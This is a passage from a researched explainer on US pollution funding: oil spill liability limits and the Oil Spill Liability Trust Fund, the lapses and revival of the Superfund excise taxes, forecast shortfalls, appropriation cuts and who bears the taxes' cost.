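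| Vessel other than an oil tanker | $1,300 per gross ton or $1.1 million, whichever is greater |
| Onshore facility, including a pipeline | $725.7 million |

(A gross ton measures a ship's internal volume rather than its weight.) Coast Guard regulations still listed these limits in February 2026. Offshore drilling operators instead owe all removal costs, plus damages up to a limit that began at $75 million and rose to about $138 million in 2018.

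When a spiller's liability is limited, the fund pays for eligible losses above the limit. A spiller that has paid more than its limit can claim the difference from the fund. The Coast Guard raised the limits in 2022 and estimated that at most three vessels a year would have spills costly enough for the increase to affect them.

Under the act, as printed on govinfo, a responsible party loses the limit on its liability if gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the spill, or if the party, its employee or its contractor caused it by breaking a federal safety, construction or operating rule. The party also loses the limit if it fails to report a spill it knows of, refuses to help with the cleanup, or disobeys certain official orders without good reason.

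The exception for broken safety rules could apply to many serious accidents, since ships and drilling rigs operate under so many rules. But the violation must be a direct cause of the spill, which leaves the two sides much to dispute in court.

The act also gives spillers a complete defence if the spill was caused solely by a natural disaster, an act of war or, in some cases, an unrelated third party. The spiller then generally owes nothing, and the fund may pay from the first dollar.

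### Claims and the caps on the fund

After a spill, the Coast Guard can draw on the fund immediately to pay for the response. People who have lost money, such as hotel owners on an oiled beach, normally claim from the spiller first. If the spiller denies the claim or does not settle it within 90 days, they can sue or claim from the fund. The government then tries to recover from the spiller what the fund has paid.

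The fund has a permanent appropriation that lets officials spend up to $150 million a year without waiting for Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. Spending beyond that generally needs a vote. The fund can pay no more than $1.5 billion for a single spill, including no more than $750 million for natural resource damages. Congress raised these two limits from the original $1 billion and $500 million in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2023.

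The cap on payments for each spill keeps one disaster from emptying the fund. The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024, enough to pay the maximum for about six spills. Because of the cap, victims of the very largest spills may get only part of what they are owed.

### One invented spill

Suppose a double-hulled tanker of 80,000 gross tons runs aground and spills most of its cargo. Cleanup costs $900 million, harm to natural resources comes to $500 million, and local people and businesses lose $600 million. For simplicity, suppose the full $2 billion is eligible for payment from the fund.

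The tanker's liability limit is 80,000 × $2,500 = $200 million. If *C* is the total cost, *L* the liability limit and *A* the most that the owner and its insurers can pay, the bill divides as follows:

spiller's share = min(*C*, *L*, *A*)

fund's share = min(*C* − spiller's share, $1.5 billion)

unpaid = *C* − spiller's share − fund's share.

If the owner can cover its limit, it pays $200 million and the fund pays $1.5 billion, leaving $300 million unpaid. If a breach of a safety rule caused the accident, *L* drops out of the formula, and the result depends entirely on how much money the owner has.

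| Case | Spiller | Fund | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion spill, limit applies | $200 million | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| $2 billion spill, no limit, rich owner | $2 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $2 billion spill, no limit, owner and insurers can pay only $200 million | $200 million | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| $600 million spill, limit applies | $200 million | $400 million | $0 |

Removing the limit makes a difference of $1.8 billion if the owner is rich, but none if the owner has nothing beyond its insurance. That could well be the case when a shipping company holds each tanker in a separate firm.

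The fund works best in the last case, where the spill costs more than the owner's limit but the excess is well below the fund's own cap. In the two cases with $300 million unpaid, which claimants receive less than they are owed would probably depend on the order in which claims arrive and whether Congress approves more money.

The table also doesn't show when payments would be made. If the owner paid nothing at first and the government had to run the $900 million cleanup itself, it would soon use up the $150 million available that year, and officials would have to ask Congress for more while oil was still coming ashore.

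### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 released more than 100 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, many times as much as the Exxon Valdez spilled. At the time, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund could spend at most $1 billion on any one spill. BP and the other responsible parties paid roughly $67 billion, which did not count towards that cap because they paid it directly to the people affected or spent it on the response.

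This is the best evidence that liability can work on a huge scale, but weak evidence that the fund can. If the same well had belonged to a company able to raise only $500 million, the company and the fund together could have paid no more than $2 billion, or 3 per cent of the $67 billion, even with today's higher cap. Part of what BP paid was probably fines and other items that the fund would never have owed, so the shortfall would have been smaller than these figures imply, though still tens of billions of dollars.

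The spill has even added to the fund, which should receive $76 million a year through 2031 under a settlement of civil penalties. If the polluter had been bankrupt, the fund would not have received this money either.

A fund large enough to pay in BP's place would be hard to build. The oil spill tax was raising roughly $500 million a year in 2015, and at that rate it would take more than a century to collect $67 billion, leaving aside interest. Catastrophic spills in American waters have been rare, and the Congressional Research Service notes the argument that preparing for one this large would cost more than it is worth. That position is reasonable if everyone understands that the fund is then meant for medium-sized spills, and that payment for the largest depends on whether the company responsible has the money.

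### Old harm, future harm and insurance

The oil fund collects money for spills that may never happen, whereas most of the harm that Superfund was meant to pay for had already happened by 1980. Nobody knew then where all the sites were, how far the chemicals had spread or how much the cleanup would cost.

Superfund can also pay for new releases, however, and the oil fund can pay for leaks from wells abandoned long ago. Under CERCLA, responsible parties owe cleanup costs for waste dumped at any time, but they owe natural resource damages only for releases on or after 11 December 1980.

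Supporters of the Superfund taxes have described them as insurance for the public, according to the Congressional Research Service. The comparison partly fits, because the industry pays a regular sum and a community with an orphan site gets help it could not afford on its own. But the companies that pay get no cover for themselves. If a chemical maker becomes a responsible party, the EPA pursues it for the cleanup regardless of how much tax it has paid. The arrangement is closer to a scheme in which all motorists contribute to a fund for people hit by uninsured drivers. Critics object that a company that pays both the tax and its own cleanup bill may pay more than the cost of the contamination it caused.

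Insurers sometimes cover past events that nobody has discovered yet. Title insurance, for instance, pays a home buyer if an old flaw in the ownership of the house comes to light. Superfund worked somewhat like this for the sites that nobody had found by 1980. But no insurer would sell fire cover on a house that had already burned down, and for a site everyone knew about, such as Love Canal, the tax just shared out the bill.

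The oil fund looks more like ordinary insurance, and it covers the companies that pay for it. A tanker owner's liability limit works like the excess on a car policy. In the invented spill, the owner pays the first $200 million and the fund pays the next $1.5 billion. But an ordinary insurer would charge more for a tanker with a bad safety record, which the oil spill tax never did.

Neither fund gives the public the assurance that an insurance policy gives its holder. Someone who loses income to an oil spill can file a claim for a definite sum and will probably receive it unless the spill is enormous. People who live beside a contaminated site have less assurance, because CERCLA doesn't require the EPA to respond to every release. If no responsible party can pay, they have to wait for the EPA to list the site, their state to accept its share of the cost, and enough money to become available.

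## How the taxes lapsed, returned and fell short of forecasts

Congress can give a new tax an expiry date, which means supporters must later pass a bill to renew it, or make it permanent, which means opponents must pass a bill to repeal it. Getting any bill through both houses is hard, so the side that needs one starts at a disadvantage.

Expiry dates are sensible because they make Congress check periodically whether a fund still needs the money. But Congress sets them years ahead, without knowing how much the fund will hold by then. The Superfund taxes ended in 1995 with decades of cleanup still to pay for, and the oil spill tax ended in 2025, when its fund held about $10 billion.

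| Tax | Lapsed after | Returned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical tax | 31 December 1995 | 1 July 2022 | 26½ years |
| Petroleum tax | 31 December 1995 | 1 January 2023 | 27 years |
| Oil spill tax | 31 December 1994 | 2006 | About 11 years |
| Oil spill tax | 31 December 2017 | 1 March 2018 | 2 months |
| Oil spill tax | 31 December 2018 | 1 January 2020 | 1 year |
| Oil spill tax | 31 December 2025 | Still expired in December 2026 | – |

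### Twenty-seven years without the Superfund taxes

After its taxes expired, Superfund could still draw on money it had already collected. According to the Congressional Research Service, this money lasted until the end of fiscal 2003 (September 2003), almost eight years after the taxes stopped. This probably made it easier for Congress to do nothing, since it did not have to replace all the lost revenue straight away. After 2003, general revenue financed most of the programme, with smaller sums from cost recoveries, fines and interest.

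The lapse cost the fund roughly $14 billion in petroleum taxes over 27 years, if recent volumes are a fair guide. The petroleum tax raised $905 million in fiscal 2024 at 16.4 cents a barrel, so companies paid it on about 5.5 billion barrels. At the old rate of 9.7 cents, the same volume would have brought in about $535 million a year. The fund also lost revenue from the chemical tax and the corporate environmental tax.

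### What the lapse did to cleanup

Annual appropriations for Superfund fell by about half during the lapse, from about $2.6 billion in fiscal 1999 to about $1.28 billion in fiscal 2023. The 1999 figure comes from GAO's testimony to the Senate in April 2025 and appears to be in recent dollars, since Congress voted nearer $1.5 billion at the time. GAO compared it with about $537 million in fiscal 2024, a fall of about four fifths. That comparison overstates the effect of the lapse, because the 2024 figure is low largely as a result of Congress cutting the appropriation after the taxes returned.

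The lapse did not force Congress to make even that cut, because Congress set Superfund's budget each year before and after 1995 and could have voted the same amount from general revenue. But once the old tax receipts had gone, almost every dollar for Superfund came from money Congress could have spent on something else, which may well have held the budget down. Nobody can say by how much, because nobody knows what Congress would have voted if the taxes had continued.

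Cleanup also slowed. GAO found that the numbers of non-federal sites joining and leaving the National Priorities List both generally declined between fiscal 1999 and fiscal 2013. EPA officials said fewer sites were leaving because annual appropriations had fallen and the remaining sites were more complex and took more time and money to clean up.

The fall in new listings is harder to link to the taxes. Officials told GAO that tight funding had led the EPA to focus on sites that actually threatened human health and had no other prospect of cleanup. But some states were also dealing with sites through their own programmes, especially when they had found a responsible party to pay. New listings then rose between 2008 and 2012, while the taxes were still lapsed. Officials attributed this to a looser EPA listing policy, cuts in state cleanup budgets, and responsible parties that had gone bankrupt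 or would not cooperate.

Individual cleanups ran late for many other reasons. Engineers found new contaminants, or found that groundwater had carried the old ones further. Heavy rain stopped work, and communities and companies disagreed about what to do. Staff shortages also contributed. The Superfund programme had the equivalent of 2,859 full-time staff in fiscal 2013 and 2,585 in fiscal 2023. GAO based its account of these causes on what EPA officials said, and officials at any agency have some reason to emphasize a lack of money. GAO also did not estimate how much each cause mattered.

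The backlog of unfunded projects is better evidence that a lack of money was delaying cleanup. By 2021, 49 sites were waiting for construction projects that the EPA could not afford to start. Congress provided the extra $3.5 billion in the infrastructure act, and the EPA (2025) reported that it committed $1.026 billion of this in fiscal 2022 and cleared the whole backlog. If technical problems or disputes had been the main obstacle at those sites, the money would not have allowed work to start so quickly.

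However, that money was general revenue. The chemical tax had been back for only three months when fiscal 2022 ended, and the petroleum tax had not yet restarted. The backlog therefore shows the harm of underfunding Superfund, but not that an industry tax had to fund it. The argument for an earmarked tax is that it provides continuing revenue. Mathy Stanislaus, who ran the EPA's waste office under President Obama, called the $3.5 billion "a great shot" but said the programme still needed a sustained source of funds.

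### How two of the taxes came back

The infrastructure act of 15 November 2021 revived the chemical tax from July 2022 until the end of 2031. The Inflation Reduction Act of 16 August 2022 revived the petroleum tax from January 2023, with no expiry date. Under the old law, the chemical tax applied whenever the petroleum tax did. The 2021 act separated them, so either can now end without the other. Congress would have to repeal the petroleum tax to end it.

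The Inflation Reduction Act also lets Superfund borrow from general revenue against future tax receipts. The fund must repay the loans with interest by the end of 2032, so borrowing can speed up cleanup but cannot increase the total money available for it.

A third law, enacted on 29 December 2022, let the EPA spend each year's tax receipts in the following fiscal year. Taxes that companies paid in fiscal 2023, for example, became available in fiscal 2024.

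### Four lapses of the oil spill tax

The oil spill tax began at 5 cents a barrel in 1990 and lapsed after five years. By fiscal 2006 the fund's balance had dropped to $485 million, less than half the $1 billion the law then allowed it to pay for a single spill.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 brought the tax back in 2006. In the 2008 bank rescue law, Congress raised the rate to 8 cents and set a rate of 9 cents from 2017. The fund then grew quickly, to $6.7 billion by the end of 2018, according to Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire* (2019).

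By then the tax was lapsing again. It lapsed for the first two months of 2018, a gap missing from the Congressional Research Service's chronology, and again for all of 2019. Argus Media estimated that refiners and importers were saving more than $1.5 million a day, which comes to about $550 million over the year.

Congress rarely recovers the revenue lost during a lapse, even if it later renews the tax. Refiners and importers usually add the tax to their prices, and they cannot charge past customers another few cents a barrel. Deborah Gordon, an excise tax specialist at the accounting firm KPMG, told Argus Media that a retroactive renewal was very unlikely, in part because Congress had not made the previous one retroactive.

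The tax returned at 9 cents in 2020, and Congress later extended it to the end of 2025. Bills in the 2023–24 Congress to make it permanent at 10 cents did not pass. The Tax Adviser's *Fuel tax expirations and new refund provisions require IRS guidance* described the tax as still expired in mid-2026, and Congress does not appear to have acted since. If Congress revived the tax from January 2027 but not retroactively, the fund would have lost about $500 million.

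### Forecasts and receipts

Early forecasts for the two revived Superfund taxes were much too high. In the fiscal 2024 budget, the White House's Office of Management and Budget expected about $2.5 billion to be available from the taxes that year, but Treasury's final count was $1.44 billion. The table lists receipts first, with the forecast in brackets.

| Fiscal year in which the EPA could spend the money | Chemical tax | Petroleum tax | Total |
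|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $760m ($1,690m) | $680m ($858m) | $1,440m ($2,548m) |
| 2025 | $557m ($1,150m) | $905m ($1,020m) | $1,462m ($2,170m) |
| 2026 | – ($697m) | – ($895m) | $1,607m ($1,592m) |
| 2027 | – ($745m) | – ($967m) | – ($1,712m) |

The forecasts for the last two years come from EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). Treasury certified the 2026 total in February 2026.

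Many accounts of the shortfall put tax receipts for fiscal 2024 at $1.2 billion instead of $1.44 billion. *Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024) reported that the chemical tax had raised only $473 million, against a forecast of almost $1.7 billion, and the petroleum tax $732 million. These were the figures in the EPA's budget documents that spring. But on 12 April 2024, three days before the article appeared, Treasury recertified the receipts, adding $287 million to the chemical tax total and subtracting $52 million from the petroleum tax total, according to the EPA's budget request for fiscal 2026 (EPA, 2025).

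GAO correctly describes the same $1.44 billion as taxes that Treasury collected in fiscal 2023. Companies paid the money that year, and the EPA could spend it the next. GAO's testimony is less clear about a later forecast of $2.17 billion, which it calls a revised estimate for fiscal 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Appropriations* shows that this forecast was for money available in fiscal 2025.

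### Why the chemical forecast was so far out

The chemical tax accounted for most of the error. In the first year, its receipts were $930 million below forecast, and petroleum tax receipts were $178 million below.

The petroleum tax was much easier to predict, because the government was already collecting the oil spill tax on the same barrels. That tax raised about $500 million a year at 9 cents. At 16.4 cents, the petroleum tax should therefore raise about

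$500 million × 16.4 / 9 = $911 million a year,

and in its first full fiscal year it raised $905 million. It had applied for only nine months of the year before. Three quarters of $911 million is $683 million, almost exactly what Treasury counted. The original forecast of $858 million would have been a reasonable guess for a full year.

Forecasters had no such guide for the chemical tax. The government had not collected it for 26 years, and Congress had just doubled the rates and made it easier to add imported substances to the list. An EPA spokesman told Bogardus and Borst that there had been "limited information and much uncertainty". A Treasury spokesperson said such gaps were not unusual for new taxes and that estimates would improve once the taxes had run for a year. That improvement took longer than a year. The forecast for fiscal 2025 was still almost 50 per cent too high, but the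 one for fiscal 2026 was within 1 per cent.

Industry groups offered a different explanation. Jennifer Gibson of the Alliance for Chemical Distribution said her members were struggling with complicated and unfinished IRS rules. She said some importers might have stopped importing certain products to avoid the trouble, though she had not heard of any member doing so. Confusion over the rules probably delayed or reduced some payments, but there is little evidence that the tax reduced trade much.

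None of these explanations accounts for the drop in chemical receipts from $760 million in the first year to $557 million in the second, since the rates had not changed. Late payments for earlier months might have inflated the first year's total.

The long-term forecast for the chemical tax looks equally doubtful. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the tax to raise nearly $15 billion over roughly ten years. Receipts averaged about $660 million a year in the first two full fiscal years. At that rate, the tax would raise a little over $6 billion by the time it expires in 2031. The petroleum tax could come close to its forecast of more than $10.5 billion over the same period, since its rate rises with inflation.

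### How tax money replaced appropriations

The EPA's briefing paper says the taxes were originally meant to add to the annual appropriation. Congress soon treated them partly as a substitute. In the spending law for fiscal 2024, it cut the Superfund appropriation by $744.5 million, to $537.7 million. The EPA used a little over half of the $1.44 billion in tax money to replace the lost general revenue and bring the affected programmes back to their 2023 level, which left about $696 million for additional work.

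The share of tax revenue that replaces money Congress used to appropriate has since grown to roughly 62 per cent. The EPA's enacted plan for fiscal 2026 includes an appropriation of $283 million, about $1 billion less than in fiscal 2023. Tax receipts are $1.61 billion, so about $600 million of that is extra money after making up for the lower appropriation.

| Fiscal year | Annual appropriation | Tax money | Total |
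|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.28bn | $0.16bn | $1.44bn |
| 2024 | $0.54bn | $1.44bn | $1.98bn |
| 2025 | $0.54bn | $1.46bn | $2.00bn |
| 2026 | $0.28bn | $1.61bn | $1.89bn |

Superfund still has more money than the old appropriation alone would have provided. But these totals leave out the $3.5 billion from the infrastructure act, which added about $1 billion a year from fiscal 2022 to 2024. The EPA had committed almost all of that money by October 2024. When it is included, the programme had less to spend in 2026 than in 2024.

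Congress appropriated $283 million for Superfund in fiscal 2026, almost exactly what the president had requested. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 President's Budget Request* compares the request of $282.8 million with a 2025 appropriation of $537.7 million, a cut of 47 per cent. The EPA's own budget tables can make the cut look like 84 per cent, because they set the $283 million beside $1.785 billion for fiscal 2025. The larger figure is the agency's final actual spending, which is not comparable with a new appropriation. The same tables show nothing for long-term cleanup in 2026, because the agency now funds that work entirely with tax money.

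Presidents of both parties have used the taxes in this way. President Biden's fiscal 2024 budget asked for an appropriation of only $356 million because the taxes were forecast to raise $2.5 billion. President Trump's fiscal 2027 budget asks for $290 million, which the Office of Management and Budget justifies by citing an expected $1.7 billion in taxes.

If Congress cuts an appropriation before the tax money arrives and the forecast proves too high, the cleanup programme is left short. When the shortfall became known in 2024, a former EPA official quoted in Inside EPA's *Superfund Tax Receipts Fall Short, Raising Fears Of New Cleanup Backlog* (2024) said a new backlog of unfunded construction projects was likely. Lisa Frank of the campaign group Environment America said the EPA might clean up fewer sites, take longer, or contain waste rather than remove it. Two years later, in its request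 for fiscal 2027, the EPA still discussed how to prevent a backlog, which suggests that a large one had not yet formed.

Susan Bodine, who led the EPA's waste office under President George W. Bush, thought the fears were exaggerated. She pointed out that the trust fund had $5.5 billion in uncommitted money, and said the EPA was more likely to get into trouble for spending too slowly. Much of that balance was probably reserved in special accounts for particular sites, which held about $3.5 billion at the end of fiscal 2024. But later figures partly support Bodine. The EPA began fiscal 2026 with $1.21 billion of uncommitted tax money, according to OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*, a copy of the budget office's spending approvals. Slow planning may be one reason, since the EPA did not send Congress its plan for the 2025 tax money until August 2025, less than two months before the fiscal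 year ended.

That reserve would cover a quarter or two of low receipts. Quarterly receipts ranged from $339 million to $484 million in fiscal 2025. The reserve would not make up for the loss of the chemical tax after 2031, which at current forecasts would reduce receipts by more than $700 million a year. Congress would then have to renew the tax, restore the appropriation or accept slower cleanup.

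### The campaign to repeal the Superfund taxes

Republicans began trying to repeal the revived taxes almost as soon as they took effect. The Chemical Tax Repeal Act, led by Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Beth Van Duyne of Texas, would have ended the chemical tax. The Pay Less at the Pump Act, led by Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming and Representative Mike Carey of Ohio, targeted the petroleum tax. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, welcomed Barrasso's bill. Chemical trade associations also made repeal a priority. The American Chemistry Council said the tax raised costs for American manufacturers and their customers and would reduce domestic manufacturing.

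On the other side, Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat who had fought for years to bring the taxes back, said they would save Americans $1.2 billion in 2024 by making polluters pay. He also said that the taxes were meant to supplement Superfund's budget and not to uphold it. These two claims conflict. A dollar of Superfund tax saves other taxpayers money only if it replaces a dollar of general revenue, and in that case it pays for no additional cleanup. (Whether the companies that pay the tax are the polluters is a separate question.)

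Pallone predicted in 2024 that Republicans would try to repeal the taxes if they won full control of Congress. They won it, and a version of Barrasso's proposal returned to the Senate, according to Congress.wiki's *Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026*. But both taxes were still in force in December 2026.

One likely reason is that cutting the appropriation, which reduced what the taxes added to cleanup, also made repeal expensive. Bodine, who also served as the EPA's top enforcement official in Trump's first term, said in 2024 that without the taxes, budget committees would have to take the money from other programmes. Congress could have dropped the taxes and kept Superfund running roughly as before when the appropriation was $1.28 billion, but with an appropriation of $283 million it would have to find more than $1 billion a year or let most of the work stop.

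### Does the oil fund still need its tax?

The case for letting the oil spill tax lapse is stronger than it ever was for the Superfund taxes. The $9.6 billion Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund earned $362 million in interest in fiscal 2024, which the Congressional Research Service says was more than recent annual appropriations from the fund. The balance can therefore grow without the tax in years when there is no major spill.

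Supporters of renewal reply that a very large spill could threaten the fund even at its present size. Because the fund can pay no more than $1.5 billion per spill, the danger would come from several large spills in a few years, or from a disaster so big that Congress raised the cap to help the victims. Three spills at the cap would take $4.5 billion of the fund's $9.6 billion. The remaining $5.1 billion would earn about $190 million a year at the 2024 interest rate of just under 4 per cent. Even without a spill, the fund's income would drop sharply if interest rates fell. At 1 per cent, $9.6 billion would earn less than $100 million a year.

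Some campaigners want the tax back to help prevent spills. In Common Dreams, Rick Steiner, a retired University of Alaska professor, proposed keeping about $5 billion for responding to spills and using the rest for prevention, which could include rescue tugs, better ship tracking, more inspections and plugging abandoned wells. His reason is that crews recover, on average, only 2 to 6 per cent of the oil from major spills at sea. The tax would also cost drivers little, since 9 cents a barrel is about a fifth of a cent per gallon. But unless Congress agrees to spend far more on prevention, the extra revenue would mostly sit in the fund.

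Only the tax behind the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has expired, not the fund itself. Flow Water Advocates' *Congress must reinstate the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)* confuses the two when it warns that without the fund, states and taxpayers may have to pay for spills. The group is worried about Line 5, a pipeline that carries more than 540,000 barrels a day under the water where Lakes Michigan and Huron meet. The fund could still pay for a Line 5 spill up to the usual cap.

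Congress could avoid guessing an expiration date by linking the tax to the fund's balance. For example, the tax might stop when the balance reached $10 billion and restart if it fell below $5 billion. Under that rule, companies would have kept paying between 1995 and 2006, as the fund fell to $485 million, and the tax would have stopped at about the time it expired in 2025.

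## Who bore the cost, and whether the polluter paid

The firm that pays a tax to the IRS does not always bear its cost. A refinery can recover the petroleum tax by charging more for petrol or paying less for crude oil, and only what it cannot recover comes out of its profits. Probst, Fullerton and colleagues (1995), in *Footing the Bill for Superfund Cleanups*, point out that individuals ultimately bear all of Superfund's costs, as customers, shareholders, bondholders, employees or managers. Economists call the final division of a tax's burden its incidence. The share that reaches buyers through higher prices is the pass-through.

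### How a tax divides between buyers and sellers

In a competitive market the split depends on elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when its price changes by 1 per cent. Let *S* be the elasticity of supply and *D* the absolute value of the elasticity of demand. Suppose a small tax of *t* per barrel raises the buyers' price by *b*, so that sellers keep *t* − *b* less than before. Buyers then cut their purchases in proportion to *D* × *b*, and sellers cut their output in proportion to *S* × (*t* − *b*). The market settles where the two cuts match, which gives

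buyers' share = *b* / *t* = *S* / (*S* + *D*).

Whichever side of the market, buyers or sellers, can more easily cut back when the price changes pays less of the tax. Most drivers cannot easily cut back on petrol, because they have to get to work whatever it costs. The table applies the formula to the 2026 petroleum tax of 18 cents a barrel (42 gallons), using an illustrative demand elasticity of −0.3.

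| Supply elasticity | Buyers' share | Price rise per barrel | Price rise per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 9 cents | 0.21 cents |
| 2 | 87% | 15.7 cents | 0.37 cents |
| Unlimited | 100% | 18 cents | 0.43 cents |

The bottom row is probably closest to the truth for fuel that Americans burn. If American refiners offer 18 cents less than other buyers, a foreign producer can send its tanker elsewhere, so the refiners have to pay the world price plus the tax. Domestic crude bears the same tax, so refiners have little untaxed oil to switch to other than oil-sands crude.

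On exported fuel, however, the refiner probably has to absorb most of the cost of the Superfund tax. Energy Marketers of America's *2026 Federal Motor Fuel Excise Tax* (2026), a notice to fuel distributors, explains that no firm in the chain can get the tax refunded. A Texas refiner selling diesel to Mexico, for example, competes with refiners elsewhere that paid no such tax on their crude.

### What the evidence on prices amounts to

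The same notice reports that refiners and importers include the tax in the wholesale price. This is consistent with full pass-through but doesn't prove it, because a seller can include a cost in its price and still have to accept a thinner margin.

The most detailed study of the old taxes is Industrial Economics' *Economic Impacts of Superfund Taxes* (1994), which the EPA commissioned. It divides each tax by the price of the product to get the most the tax could raise that price, which would happen if buyers paid all of it. For crude oil, the ratio was never more than 0.06 per cent before 1987, and was between 0.48 and 0.90 per cent after Congress raised the rate. For most chemicals it was below 2 per cent, but for xylene it was 4.3 per cent in 1991, because Congress had refunded the tax on some forms of xylene and temporarily doubled the rate on the rest to recover the money.

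Industrial Economics concluded that buyers probably paid most of the tax, because demand for oil and for many feedstocks responds little to price. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers' trade association, also wrote in *Economic Impact of a Repeal of the Superfund Tax on Chemicals* (2025) that firms pass the tax along to customers. It put the demand elasticity for basic chemicals at 0.36 and the price effect of the revived tax at under 1 per cent for the 22 chemicals it could study. If the supply elasticity were 2, for example, buyers would bear 2 / (2 + 0.36), or about 85 per cent, of the tax.

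The Council estimated that output of those chemicals, worth $82 billion in 2023, could have been $314 million higher without the tax. Its own inputs imply at most about $295 million (1 per cent × 0.36 × $82 billion), since the price effect was below 1 per cent. Both figures are less than 0.5 per cent of output.

None of this work compared prices before and after a tax change. The lapses in the taxes are poor natural experiments. The oil spill tax, 9 cents a barrel, lapsed for all of 2019, but the price of oil can change by more than that in an afternoon. The lapse also benefited every American refinery at once, leaving no taxed domestic group for comparison. The case for near-complete pass-through therefore rests on theory, elasticity estimates and sellers' reports, which agree.

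### Households and the revived taxes

Official estimates of who bore these taxes are limited. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which analyses tax bills for Congress, published tables showing how the Inflation Reduction Act would change each income group's taxes. *Distributional Effects of Title I* covers the law's whole tax title, and *Distributional Effects of Selected Provisions* (2022) covers a batch of provisions. Neither isolates the petroleum tax, and the chemical tax came back under a different law. The first table attributes excise taxes to consumers, so it assumes full pass-through rather than estimating it. Gale and Buhl add in *Putting JCT's Score of the Inflation Reduction Act Into Context* that the committee's report left out the act's health insurance subsidies, so even the totals show only part of the act's effect on households.

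Scaling down an industry estimate for a much larger tax gives a rough figure for what the petroleum tax costs households. In 2016 President Obama proposed a tax of $10.25 a barrel. The American Petroleum Institute's *The Oil Tax Proposal and Household Impacts* (2016) estimated its annual cost at $144.52 for a household earning under $15,000 and $514.36 for one earning over $70,000. The petroleum tax is about a fifty-seventh as large, so by the same reasoning it costs these households about $2.50 and $9 a year.

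API's main point was that the poorer group would pay more than four times as large a share of its income, and this applies to any per-barrel tax passed on in pump prices. Much of general revenue comes from income tax, which takes a larger share of high incomes, so funding Superfund with an oil tax instead shifts some of the cost to poorer households. The sums are tiny, however. The Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, estimated that the revived petroleum tax would eliminate about 2,000 full-time jobs nationally and reduce economic output by less than 0.05 per cent.

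### Which industries and firms paid the old taxes

*Superfund for Environmental Taxes*, an early IRS article by Barnhardt, reported revenue of $229.2 million for the first full year, with 15 per cent from petroleum and 66 per cent from petrochemicals. These shares nearly matched the 15 and 65 per cent Congress had planned in 1980. The changes of 1986 then moved most of the burden away from chemicals.

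| Source of Superfund tax revenue | First full year | 1987–91 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 85% | 20% |
| Petroleum | 15% | 45% |
| Corporate income | – | 35% |

Total revenue had roughly quadrupled, and nearly all the increase came from oil companies and corporations in general. Chemical makers were not paying much less than before.

Ethylene alone brought in about a third of chemical tax revenue between 1987 and 1991, according to Industrial Economics. Ethylene, propylene, xylene, benzene and chlorine together supplied more than 80 per cent. Industry uses so little mercury and arsenic that mercury raised only about $110,000 in five years and arsenic about $6,000, which was probably less than the arsenic tax cost to administer.

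The corporate environmental tax fell mostly on large companies. In 1990 only 12,199 of 3.7 million corporate returns showed any liability for it, and firms with more than $250 million in assets paid 89 per cent of the total. Oil and chemical companies were among the largest payers of this tax too, with about 9 and 8 per cent of the total between 1987 and 1990, but insurers paid 7 per cent, and communications companies and banks paid 6 per cent each.

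*Why Have Separate Environmental Taxes?* (Fullerton, 1996) traced the costs from the taxed industries to their customers. It used an input-output model, a table of how much each of 41 industries buys from the others. If crude oil costs more, so does diesel, then haulage, then everything that travels by lorry. Solving all 41 price equations together gives the final effect on each industry's costs. The price of refined petroleum rose by 1.08 per cent, transport by 0.86 per cent, farm products by 0.28 per cent and finance by 0.08 per cent. Every price rose, including those of industries that paid no tax directly.

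These figures greatly overstate Superfund's effect on prices, because the model also included the taxes on petrol, diesel, air travel and lorries. The Superfund excise taxes supplied only about 3 per cent of the revenue from the taxes Fullerton listed. The model assumes that firms pass on all their costs, so it cannot show whether they do. It does show that if they do, Congress cannot keep the burden on a chosen industry, because other industries use its products.

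### The cost of paying a small tax

Fullerton also complained that separate taxes waste effort. Most of the work of complying with a tax is figuring out what is taxable, which takes as long at a rate of 0.1 per cent as at 30 per cent. A low rate therefore means a high compliance cost for each dollar raised.

Complying with the petroleum tax cost little relative to the revenue it raised. In 1992 it had at most 341 taxpayers, who paid an average of $1.6 million each. The chemical tax had 452, paying an average of $558,000, and the tax on imported substances had 138, paying about $120,000. The IRS estimated that the environmental tax form took an average firm about 37 hours, including record-keeping. If each firm did that work four times a year at $100 an hour, complying with the chemical tax would have cost firms $6.6 million in total, or less than 3 per cent of the revenue. For the tax on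 imported substances, compliance would have cost 12 per cent of the revenue.

Fullerton's most striking estimate concerns the corporate environmental tax. It used the same measure of income as the alternative minimum tax, a parallel system that large firms had to check each year, but 70 per cent of the companies that owed the environmental tax did not owe the minimum tax. A survey of 365 big companies had found that those subject to the minimum tax spent 16.9 per cent more on compliance, or $265,330 each. Fullerton applied this sum to the 1,952 very large firms that owed only the environmental tax:

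1,952 × $265,330 = $518 million,

which was as much as the tax raised that year.

It is hard to believe that very large firms spent $265,000 complying with an environmental tax that averaged roughly $146,000. Fullerton concedes that firms may work harder to reduce the 20 per cent minimum tax than the 0.12 per cent environmental tax, and nearly all the surveyed companies already calculated the minimum tax whether or not they owed it. Industrial Economics argued that the environmental tax added little work because it used figures the companies already reported. That is probably closer to the truth. Congress left this tax out when it revived the Superfund taxes, and the two it restored have few payers.

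### Did the taxed firms cause the contamination?

Campaigners describe the Superfund taxes as "polluter pays" taxes, as in Environment America's *Reinstated 'polluter pays' taxes should speed up lagging toxic waste cleanup* (2021). That label is literally true only if the taxed firms caused the contamination, today's firms are answerable for what was dumped decades ago, and they bear the cost rather than passing it on.

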